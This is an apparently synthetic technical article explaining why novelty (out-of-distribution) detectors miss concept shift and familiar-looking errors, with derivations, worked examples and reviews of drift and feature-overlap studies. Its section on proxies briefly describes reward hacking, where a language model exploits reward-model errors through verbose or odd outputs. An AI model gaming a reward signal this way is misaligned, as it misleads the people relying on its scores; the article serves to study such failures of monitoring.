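# Why novelty detection misses concept shift and familiar-looking errors

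## Novelty scores, distribution shift and proxies

Novelty detection, which research papers mostly call out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that differ from a machine learning model's training data. Engineers use it as a safety check because good accuracy on test data is weak evidence of how a model will perform on kinds of input that the test data lacked. A system that recognizes such inputs can pass them to a person or give the model's output less weight. Novelty detection assumes that a model is reliable on inputs resembling its training data and unreliable on others. This assumption is often good, but it fails when a model gives wrong outputs for inputs that look ordinary.

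A reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs, makes a convenient running example. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it so that the chosen answer gets a higher number than the rejected one. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

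1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 0.88. After training, the reward model scores answers that no person has rated. In the simplest use, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that a reward model trained last year on rated answers is now scoring new ones, and its developers want to know when to distrust it.

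### Two ways for data to change

Write X for what the model receives, here a prompt together with an answer, and Y for the correct label, here how good the answer really is. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input and label occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the rule that links an input to its correct label. The rule is a probability because two careful raters can disagree about the same answer. Either can change without the other changing.

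Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the rule linking inputs to correct outputs stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now runs at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. The reward model undergoes covariate shift if users who asked for recipes start asking for tax advice.

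Concept shift is a change in the rule that relates inputs to labels, whether or not the inputs change too. In 2017, for example, two American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure in adults from 140/90 to 130/80. Neurology Reviews (2018) reported that the share of American adults with hypertension rose from roughly 32% to 46%, or about thirty million more people, although nobody's blood pressure had changed. A classifier trained on older records would now mislabel a reading of 135/85, even though such readings are very ordinary. The reward model has the same problem with an answer that names the holder of a public office. Raters may have approved the answer last year, but if an election has since changed who holds the office, the same words are now false.

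The terminology is inconsistent. Researchers who study data streams, such as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), call a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. Hinder and colleagues also note that some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists concept shift as a synonym of real drift and allows P(X) to change at the same time, whereas Hodge and colleagues require P(X) to stay fixed.

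The terminology is more misleading in image recognition, where "concept shift" or "semantic shift" often means the arrival of new classes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X), but their example is a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, loosen the standard definition because, they argue, the rule for labelling images rarely changes while the images stay the same. They then test for concept shift using two collections of small photographs with no classes in common. A novelty detector can pick up a fox because it is a new kind of input, but it has nothing to detect in a blood pressure of 135/85, which is a familiar input even if its correct label has changed. A paper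 that reports success at detecting "concept shift" may therefore have tested only new classes.

### From a score to an alarm

A novelty score is a number that measures how much a new input differs from the training inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses an early and still common score, the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer, and treats a low value as a warning. Many later methods measure distance instead, usually in the model's representation, the internal features it computes from an input. One method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and measures how far a new input is from the distribution of its predicted class (the Mahalanobis distance). Another uses the angle between the input's features and the center of each class.

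Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a novelty score for the reward-model setting. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction is accurate for answers like those and poor for strange ones, so its squared error, α, serves as the score. They subtract it from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λα

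where λ sets the weight of the penalty. No alarm ever sounds under this scheme, and a strange answer simply has to earn a higher reward to win.

To turn novelty scores into an alarm, developers choose a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. The share of harmless cases flagged is the false-alarm rate. When bad cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a detector that catches 80% of the bad ones with a 5% false-alarm rate raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" doesn't set a specific target.

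AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) trained networks on twenty breeds of dog and measured how well several scores picked out five other breeds. The angle-based score reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a network pretrained on a large general image collection that included some of the "new" breeds. On networks trained from scratch, the angle-based score reached 0.69, and two versions of the Mahalanobis score reached 0.52 and 0.49, about the same as guessing.

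An AUROC depends on which cases the experimenter counts as bad. In the dog test, these were the unfamiliar cases, so a detector could score 0.94 and still be poor at separating right outputs from wrong ones, which is what users care about.

Some detectors try to measure epistemic uncertainty more directly. This is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it, unlike the disagreement among raters that remains no matter how many are hired. Developers often estimate it by training several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among them as uncertainty. The models learn much the same thing where training data are plentiful and can differ where data are thin. However, they can also all learn the same mistake and agree on it. Running one network several times with random parts switched off can stand in for an ensemble and takes less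 compute.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models can move in opposite directions. The experiment measured how far a language model's answers lay from the center of a reward model's training data, and how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about those answers. It compared language models trained with different strengths of a setting that holds a model near its starting point. As that setting rose, the answers moved steadily closer to the reward model's training data while the ensemble's uncertainty steadily increased, so a developer who monitored only distance would have missed the growing uncertainty.

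### Proxies and exploited errors

The reward model matters because it is used as a proxy, a measurable score that is optimized in place of the true value, which here is how good an answer is. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which raising the proxy first improves the true value and later damages it. The model being optimized gets better at earning the proxy's score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score measures the wrong thing. In overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task.

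Yu and colleagues show the pattern with best-of-N sampling on grade-school math problems. As the number of candidate answers grew, the accuracy of the selected answer rose to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates, because each extra candidate was another chance to find one that the reward model overrated. With the novelty penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1%, so penalizing strange answers prevented much of the loss. The method relies on the reward model being roughly right about typical answers, and on overrated answers being atypical.

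An exploited error is an output that scores well on the proxy because the proxy is wrong about it. Most papers call the process that produces these errors reward hacking, but the term is loosely defined. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools eleven public datasets, had to reconcile a different labeling scheme for each source. An exploited error doesn't have to look unusual. Lambert mentions language models that learn to repeat rare word fragments because of a quirk in the reward model, and raters have approved almost nothing that resembles such text. The same passage mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and these may resemble many answers that raters approved.

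### Familiar and wrong

Whether an input is familiar and whether the model scores it correctly are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The score is about right | The score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary operation; trust is justified | Familiar-looking error; no alarm sounds |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm; the system may discard a good output | The alarm does its job |

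Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) worked through these combinations for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that researchers should judge a safety monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for this. In one of their examples, which belongs in the lower-left cell, a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly still got 80.4% right after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

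For the upper-right cell, Guérin and colleagues asked what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which images came from the ordinary test set and which came from elsewhere. They tested it on 27 collections of unfamiliar images and two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were distorted versions of known classes, or when an attacker had altered them to fool the network. Since this detector flags every unfamiliar image, all the errors it missed were on familiar ones, and better novelty detection could not have caught them.

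The 7% depends on how many strange inputs the experimenter mixes in, so it should not be applied to other settings. For example, suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and, necessarily, on every image from a new class. On 10,000 of each, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses the 500 on familiar images, or just under 5%. On 10,000 familiar images and only 100 new ones, it makes 600 errors, and the detector misses the same 500, or about 83%. As strange inputs become rarer in deployment, a larger share of errors falls in the familiar-and-wrong cell, even though the model is no worse.

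A model can be wrong about familiar-looking inputs for two reasons. The first is that the correct label changed after training, so an answer that used to be right, such as how to classify a blood pressure of 135/85 or who holds an office, is now wrong. The second is that the model was wrong from the start. Hodge and colleagues describe such gaps inside the region that a model supposedly covers, for example in a traffic-sign detector that never learned one particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. A reward model that learned to overrate long answers because its raters liked length is another example.

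The two kinds of error leave different evidence. Existing labels can expose a model that was wrong from the start, provided the labels are correct. If the raters shared the model's bias, exposing the error takes a better judge. After a rule changes, the model still gets the same good score on last year's test set, because those labels follow the old rule, and the incoming inputs may look exactly as they did before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a detector without labels can find only changes that also shift the distribution of inputs.

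## Why scores computed from inputs cannot register a changed rule

A novelty score is calculated from an input and can also use anything retained from training. Once training ends, only the input varies, so the score for a familiar input stays the same even if its correct label changes. For some models, a short formula gives the model's uncertainty, and readers can check this exactly by seeing whether the labels appear in the formula.

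### A variance with no labels in it

A Gaussian process is a model that predicts a number for each input, together with a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and it assumes that similar inputs have similar values. Rasmussen and Williams derive the standard formulas in *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes. For a new input x\*, they are

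mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here y is the list of training labels, K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, k\* lists the similarities between the new input and each training input, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The predictive variance is the uncertainty before any data minus an amount that depends on how close the training inputs are to the new input. If the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the labels affect the mean but not the variance.

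With a single training point, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. If the kernel variance k(x, x) is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the prediction at the training point has mean y/1.1 and variance 1 − 1/1.1. The table gives the results for either label, and for two observations at the same point.

| Labels observed at the point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| −1 | −0.909 | 0.091 |
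| +1 and +1 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 0.048 |

Suppose the label was +1 during training and the rule has since reversed, so the correct value is −1. The prediction is now wrong by 1.909, but the variance is still only 0.091. In the last row, a second observation contradicts the first, yet the variance halves because the formula depends on how many observations are near the point, not on whether they agree.

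*Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) notes that a planner who knows where the robots will measure can compute the predictive variance everywhere before they take any measurements, because the variance does not depend on the labels. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) shows that the covariance between two test points does not depend on the labels either. A score built from these covariances would therefore also fail to register a changed rule.

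### Leverage and random network distillation

Statisticians had a novelty score long before neural networks. In linear regression, the leverage of an input x is

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

where each row of X is one training input. Take five inputs, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and fit a straight line with an intercept. Their leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the inputs at the ends count as the most unusual. If every label equals its input, the fitted line has slope 1. Reverse the sign of every label and the slope becomes −1, but all five leverages stay the same. Leverage measures how strongly the fitted value at a point would respond to a change in that point's label, and computing it doesn't require knowing the label.

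In linear regression with an intercept, leverage increases linearly with the squared Mahalanobis distance from the center of the training inputs. The Mahalanobis scores that engineers use on neural networks therefore cannot register a changed rule either. The per-class version uses labels to group the training examples, but not to score a new input.

Random network distillation applies the idea to neural networks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to encourage a game-playing program to visit new situations. One network, with fixed random weights, converts each input into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers on the inputs seen so far, and its squared error on a new input is the novelty score. In a test on handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on a mix of zeros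 and one other digit. Its error on unseen examples of the other digit was lower when the mix contained more examples of that digit.

Burda and colleagues chose the arbitrary target to avoid a problem with earlier methods, which scored novelty by how badly a network predicted what would happen next in the game. A program rewarded for such errors could get stuck watching something unpredictable, such as static on a television. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, which removes that source of error. But the calculation also leaves out the correct answers to the task. Burda and colleagues interpret the error as uncertainty about predicting a function that equals zero everywhere, so the score treats the data as if every label were zero.

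Yu and colleagues' novelty penalty works the same way, except that its target is a reward model's internal features instead of random numbers. People's ratings shaped those features during training. If raters later change their minds about a familiar kind of answer, the features and the penalty stay the same.

### Where labels do enter

Labels can affect an uncertainty score through the settings of the model. The kernel of a Gaussian process has settings of its own, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance, and developers usually fit these and the noise variance to the data. They do so by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed labels:

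log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

This formula does contain y. The choice of settings can change the variance a great deal. *Regression* gives an example with data from a process that has a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. When the length-scale is fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise level is 0.00005 and the error bars widen rapidly away from the data. With a length-scale of 3, the best-fitting noise level is 0.89.

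For the contradictory pair in the table above, refitting the noise variance to the labels +1 and −1 while keeping the kernel fixed raises it from 0.1 to about 1.41. The variance at that point then rises from 0.048 to 0.41, but this warns of the contradiction only after someone has collected the second label.

Refitting can also fail to reveal a change. Suppose the rule reverses everywhere, so that y becomes −y, and the developer replaces the whole training set with newly labeled copies of the same inputs. The first term of the marginal likelihood multiplies labels in pairs, so the minus signs cancel. The best-fitting settings and the variance at every input therefore stay the same, although every prediction changes sign.

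Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can be independent of the labels, even though each member learns from them. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, analyzed an idealized case in which the networks are infinitely wide and differ only in their random starting weights. In their formulas, the variance of the ensemble's predictions doesn't depend on the labels, although the average prediction does. They also proved that the expected error of random network distillation matches the variance of such an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In a simulation with ten training points, the gap between the two shrank as the networks became wider.

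Zanger and colleagues leave open the case of real networks, which have finite width and learn features from their labels. Labels can therefore influence how much the members of a practical ensemble disagree. However, the training labels follow the old rule, so an ensemble trained on medical records from before 2017 will agree that a blood pressure of 135/85 is normal. Retraining on current records could produce disagreement, but a developer who has those records can compare them directly with the model's predictions.

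### The general limit

The same limit holds for every detector that works without new labels. Suppose a detector receives a batch of n inputs, and let T(x₁, …, xₙ) equal 1 if it raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The detector may have unlimited computing power and may use the model's outputs, confidence and internal features, the disagreement within an ensemble, and the entire original training set. All of this information either existed before deployment or can be computed from the inputs.

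Now compare two situations. In one, the rule P(Y | X) is the same as in training. In the other, the rule has changed. The mix of inputs is the same in both, so any given batch is equally likely in both. The probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ T(x₁, …, xₙ) · P(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible batches (for continuous inputs, it becomes an integral). The new labels don't appear anywhere in this expression, so it has the same value in both situations. When the rule has changed, that value is the detection rate. When it hasn't, the value is the false-alarm rate. The two are equal at every threshold, which means an AUROC of 0.5.

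When the rule linking inputs to labels changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, a detector that sees only inputs raises an alarm as often as it would without the change. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore catches 5% of such changes, and one tuned to catch 80% of them also raises a false alarm in 80% of periods without a change. Larger batches don't help. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't either, because each batch then triggers an alarm with some probability, and the average of that probability is still the same before and after the change. The result holds even if the inputs depend on one another, as long as the distribution of the whole batch stays the same, including any patterns in the order or timing of its inputs.

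A score computed from inputs cannot detect a changed rule, but it may still rank individual errors better than chance. A blood-pressure classifier trained on the old threshold of 140/90 is probably less confident near that threshold than far from it. A low-confidence warning might then flag a reading of 135/85, which the classifier gets wrong under the new guideline. But the warning would also have flagged that reading under the old guideline, when the classifier was right. The number of warnings per thousand patients is the same before and after the change, so the hospital cannot use it to tell that the classifier is out of date. If the new rule had affected readings about which the classifier was confident, the warnings would have missed those errors too.

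A detector can overcome this limit only with information that depends on the new rule. Fresh labels are the obvious source. The section on fresh labels and audits covers detectors that use them, as well as a corresponding limit on training a model against a verifier, which is an automatic checker of the model's answers.

### When the inputs move as well

Often a rule changes while the inputs are also changing, and a label-free detector may then raise an alarm. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such a detector from a score for single inputs. The detector scores every input in a reference window from the training period and every input in a recent window. For each possible score, it compares the share of each window that falls at or below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). A large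 gap means that the recent inputs, or the model's responses to them, differ from the earlier ones. The paper assumes that true labels are unavailable right after a prediction, so the recent window contains only inputs and the model's predicted labels.

An alarm from such a test is evidence of movement in the inputs, but the movement may have several explanations. Imagine a clinic whose classifier predicts disease whenever a blood test is positive. In the training period, half the patients had the disease. The test was positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so 55% of all patients tested positive, and the classifier was wrong about 15% of them. This month only 27% of patients test positive. With enough patients, any reasonable test will sound an alarm. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

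| | Fewer people with the marker are coming in; a positive test means what it did | The disease has become rarer; the test behaves as before on ill and healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Share testing positive | 27% | 27% |
| Chance that a positive patient is ill | 82% | 33% |
| Classifier's error rate | 13% | 19% |

The classifier has become slightly more accurate under the first explanation, covariate shift, but less accurate under the second, label shift, where most of its positive predictions are now wrong. Label shift changes how common the classes are but not the inputs typical of each class, so it also changes P(Y | X), here from 82% to 33% for a positive test. No analysis of this month's test results can show which explanation is right. Definitive diagnoses for twenty of the positive patients probably could, since about sixteen would be ill under covariate shift and about seven under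 label shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a similar example with two overlapping bell curves in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They also prove a general result. Suppose someone has perfect knowledge of both the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs. That person can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible new rule.

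If two rules both fit the data, the first makes some label more likely than the second does on certain inputs. A classifier that outputs that label on those inputs is more accurate under the first rule, so its accuracy remains unknown. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data works for every kind of shift. In the clinic example, a method that correctly returns 13% in one case must be wrong in the other.

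### What label-free methods assume

Label-free methods work when an assumption links inputs to labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions a learner needs when it has labeled examples from one distribution and only unlabeled examples from another. Garg and colleagues describe two assumptions that are sufficient for estimating a classifier's accuracy.

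Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the old labeled data to match the new mix of inputs, provided that every new input is of a kind that could have occurred in training. In the clinic, positive patients get a weight of 0.27/0.55, or about 0.49, and negative patients get 0.73/0.45, or about 1.62. The old data contained 10% false positives and 5% false negatives, which after reweighting add up to the 13% in the table.

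The other is label shift, where the developer assumes that the test still catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. Then 27% of tests can be positive only if 10% of patients are ill. Ill patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy patients a weight of 1.8, which gives the error rate of 19%. In this case the developer can detect a changed rule and measure its size from unlabeled data, because the assumption rules out every other explanation.

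Garg and colleagues also propose a more practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. The developer takes old labeled data that the classifier did not train on and finds a confidence threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on that data. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, 10% of the cases fall below the threshold. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases below the same threshold.

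This method works well on many benchmarks. On new and differently collected versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, its estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for an estimate based on how often two separately trained models disagreed. On Amazon reviews, the errors were 1.6 and 17.9 points. The method did worse when known classes contained kinds of object that the training data lacked. For one collection of animal photographs, its average error rose from 4.2 points on familiar subgroups to 11.4 on new ones.

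The method assumes that a given confidence threshold still separates right from wrong predictions in the same proportions as before. Garg and colleagues prove that this assumption holds in a simple model where a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature and the usefulness of that feature changes. They also show that, in the same model, the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature starts to take a narrower range of values. A changed rule breaks the assumption more directly. If a two-class classifier is 90% accurate and the correct labels all reverse while the inputs stay the same, its true accuracy falls to 10%, but the estimate stays at 90% because the confidences haven't changed.

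A well-known result in learning theory shows where a changed rule fits in the arithmetic. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a model's error on new data. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the theory to product reviews and similar text, gives the bound as

new error ≤ old error + ½ · divergence + β

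The old error comes from labeled training-period data. The divergence measures how much the old and new inputs differ in how often pairs of candidate models disagree on them, and a developer can estimate it from unlabeled samples. The last term, β, is the joint error, which is the smallest total of old and new error that any single candidate model can achieve. It is small if some model does well on both the old and new data.

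Suppose a classifier learned the old blood-pressure threshold perfectly and is applied to the same population after the guideline changes. Its error under the old rule is zero, and so is the divergence. The change moved about 14% of adults into the hypertensive category. Any single model must be wrong about each of those people under either the old rule or the new one, so β is at least 14%, and the old classifier achieves that minimum. The bound is therefore 14%, which is also the classifier's true error under the new rule. All of it comes from β, the only term that cannot be estimated from unlabeled data.

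Later work has not removed this difficulty. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that a developer typically cannot compute the joint error directly. The natural way to estimate it is to train a model on labeled samples from both periods and check it on further data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists an analysis that estimates the term consistently, but only when some labels from the new data are available.

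The joint error also matters for methods that try to solve the problem by training a representation in which old and new inputs look alike. This lowers the divergence, and would also make a detector that measures distance in that representation less likely to flag new inputs. The survey describes two papers with counterexamples in which the inputs match closely and the model has low error on the old data but still does badly on the new data. One of the papers attributes this mainly to a difference between the old and new rules.

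Drift detectors for data streams work differently, on the assumption that a change in the rule will also change the inputs. In *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2022), for example, the developer trains the main model, called the teacher, on an initial labeled batch. A second model, the student, then learns to predict the teacher's outputs on the same batch. During deployment both models process each new input, and a standard statistical test checks for a lasting rise in how often they disagree. When the test detects one, the system raises an alarm, and the developer gets labels for a recent batch and retrains both models.

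STUDD assumes that a student trained to imitate the teacher on familiar inputs will imitate it less well on unfamiliar ones, so the disagreement rate is a novelty score. Both models are fixed functions of the input between retrainings, so the proof above applies. If the rule changes and the inputs don't, the student still predicts the teacher's outputs as well as before, whether or not those outputs are still correct.

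Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams. Nobody knew exactly when each stream had changed, so they used the first alarm from a detector with access to every label, which raised an alarm on 16 streams. STUDD missed the change on 3 of those and raised no false alarms. A method that monitored the distribution of each input feature missed none but raised false alarms on 4. Because STUDD raised alarms less readily, it needed much less labeling. On a stream for recognizing buildings near the Rialto bridge in Venice, it needed labels for 21% of the data and classified about as well as the feature-monitoring method, which needed labels for all of it.

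These results show that inputs often change around the time a model starts to fail. They are weaker evidence about changed rules, because the reference detector responds to any rise in errors, including one caused by unfamiliar inputs. For example, STUDD did well on a stream for identifying flying insects, but researchers had introduced the abrupt change in that stream into the input features.

In a stream of bicycle-rental records, the task was to predict whether rentals would be high or low. Around the 5,000th record, the teacher did no better than chance, but the student predicted the teacher's outputs perfectly, so the method raised no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues explain this by noting that the method assumes both models fit the data well, and that a weak teacher can be too easy to imitate. But a good fit in training isn't enough, because a teacher that was accurate under the old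 rule is just as easy to imitate after the rule changes. They acknowledge this wider limit and suggest combining label-free methods with any labels that arrive, even if those are few or late.

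## When a new input looks familiar to the detector

Detectors can also miss inputs that are obviously new, such as a dog shown to a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Most detectors measure familiarity using the network's internal features, and two inputs that look very different to a person can have nearly the same features. If a new class produces the same distribution of features as a familiar one, no score computed from those features can separate the two. The network still gives each new input one of its old labels, so every such miss is a familiar-looking error.

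### Mahalanobis distance step by step

The Mahalanobis score is the most widely used distance of this kind. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that later work builds on. It needs a trained classifier and its labeled training set, but no retraining.

The developer first runs every training image through the network and records its features, usually the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. Averaging these lists within each class gives a mean μ for that class. The developer then measures how features vary around their class means, pooling all the classes, which gives a single covariance matrix Σ. For a new input with features z, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

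score = smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The last step is to set a threshold. Researchers usually choose the value that 95% of familiar inputs fall below, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. An input 4 units from the mean along the first feature scores 4²/4 = 4. An input only 2 units from the mean along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, so it counts as much less familiar.

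Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and tested whether it could detect photographs of house numbers as new. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier's top probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Adjusting each image slightly before scoring it and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96%. They also found that features from earlier layers often separated new images from familiar ones better than the final features did.

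### Dogs with the features of cats

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case than house numbers, which look nothing like animals or vehicles. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labeled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

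This happens because a network improves its training score by finding features that separate its own classes, and fur or pointed ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck. The training set contains no dogs, so learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog would not improve the score.

Li and colleagues then asked how much of the error in larger networks comes from overlapping features and how much from using the features badly. They took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and three sets of new images: objects from other ImageNet classes (ImageNet-OOD), close-up textures, and plants and animals. For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier, called the Oracle, on features of both familiar and new images. Real detectors can't be trained this way because their developers don't know in advance which new inputs will arrive. On the harder sets, even the Oracle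 could not fully separate held-out familiar and new images.

They call the Oracle's shortfall irreducible and say that no feature-based method could remove it. That claim is slightly too strong, because the Oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, and a curved boundary might separate some inputs that a flat one can't. The shortfall is better read as an estimate of the overlap.

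The other part of the error comes from features that don't distinguish the new inputs from familiar ones. Suppose that every feature of familiar inputs varies independently with variance 1, and that a new class differs from them by 4 units in a single feature. Squared distance computed on that feature alone detects the new class with an AUROC of 0.995. Now add 999 features that behave identically in both groups. The squared distance of familiar inputs then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the new class adds only 16 to the average, so the AUROC drops to about 0.60.

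To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to familiar and new features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions differed for each set of new images. In one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but considerably worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. A developer who has only familiar data can't tell which directions will matter.

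### Confidence, ensembles and larger models

Another option is to use the classifier's confidence. A network computes its confidence from its final features, so where dogs and cats have the same features, they also get the same confidence. Li and colleagues also point out that confidence measures how sure the network is about which of its known labels to give, not whether the input is new.

An input can be familiar and still hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks give these low confidence even though they come from the same source as the training data. Confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also often gave new images high confidence, and their scores detected photographs of striped textures no better than chance. A detector that used the top probability, with its false-alarm rate set to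 5%, missed 66.5% of new images on average across 14 networks and the three sets of new images. A language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar test data, but at the same false-alarm rate its confidence scores missed about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection of image captions.

Ensembles and related methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty, but Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity too. With unlimited familiar data, a model would become certain of its parameters, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they estimated the uncertainty in the last layer of a three-class network, detection worsened as the training set grew.

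The argument is most convincing for models with a fixed set of parameters. A Gaussian process stays uncertain about inputs far from its data, no matter how much data it has elsewhere. But its kernel determines what counts as far. If the kernel compares features in which dogs and cats overlap, the variance for a dog is small.

Larger networks trained on more varied data do better, because they learn more distinctions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector using the top probability from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD. The largest version of DINOv2, which Meta trained on a vast image collection without labels, missed 56%. The Oracle's error was still more than 5% with DINOv2's features, and Li and colleagues found that this part of the error shrank very slowly with scale.

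Developers can also show the classifier examples of unfamiliar things during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Developers can instead train the network to give uncertain predictions for a broad set of unfamiliar images. This helped on most of the tests for new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

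### Changes of class that a network ignores

Researchers had noticed the underlying problem years earlier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains one number per class, which together determine the prediction, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the classifier backwards to produce an image.

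The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adjusting an image until its class scores matched those of a different one produced nearly the same result with an ordinary network. A confidence-based detector would give both images the same score. The numbers ignored in classification still differ, so a detector that used them could have noticed the change.

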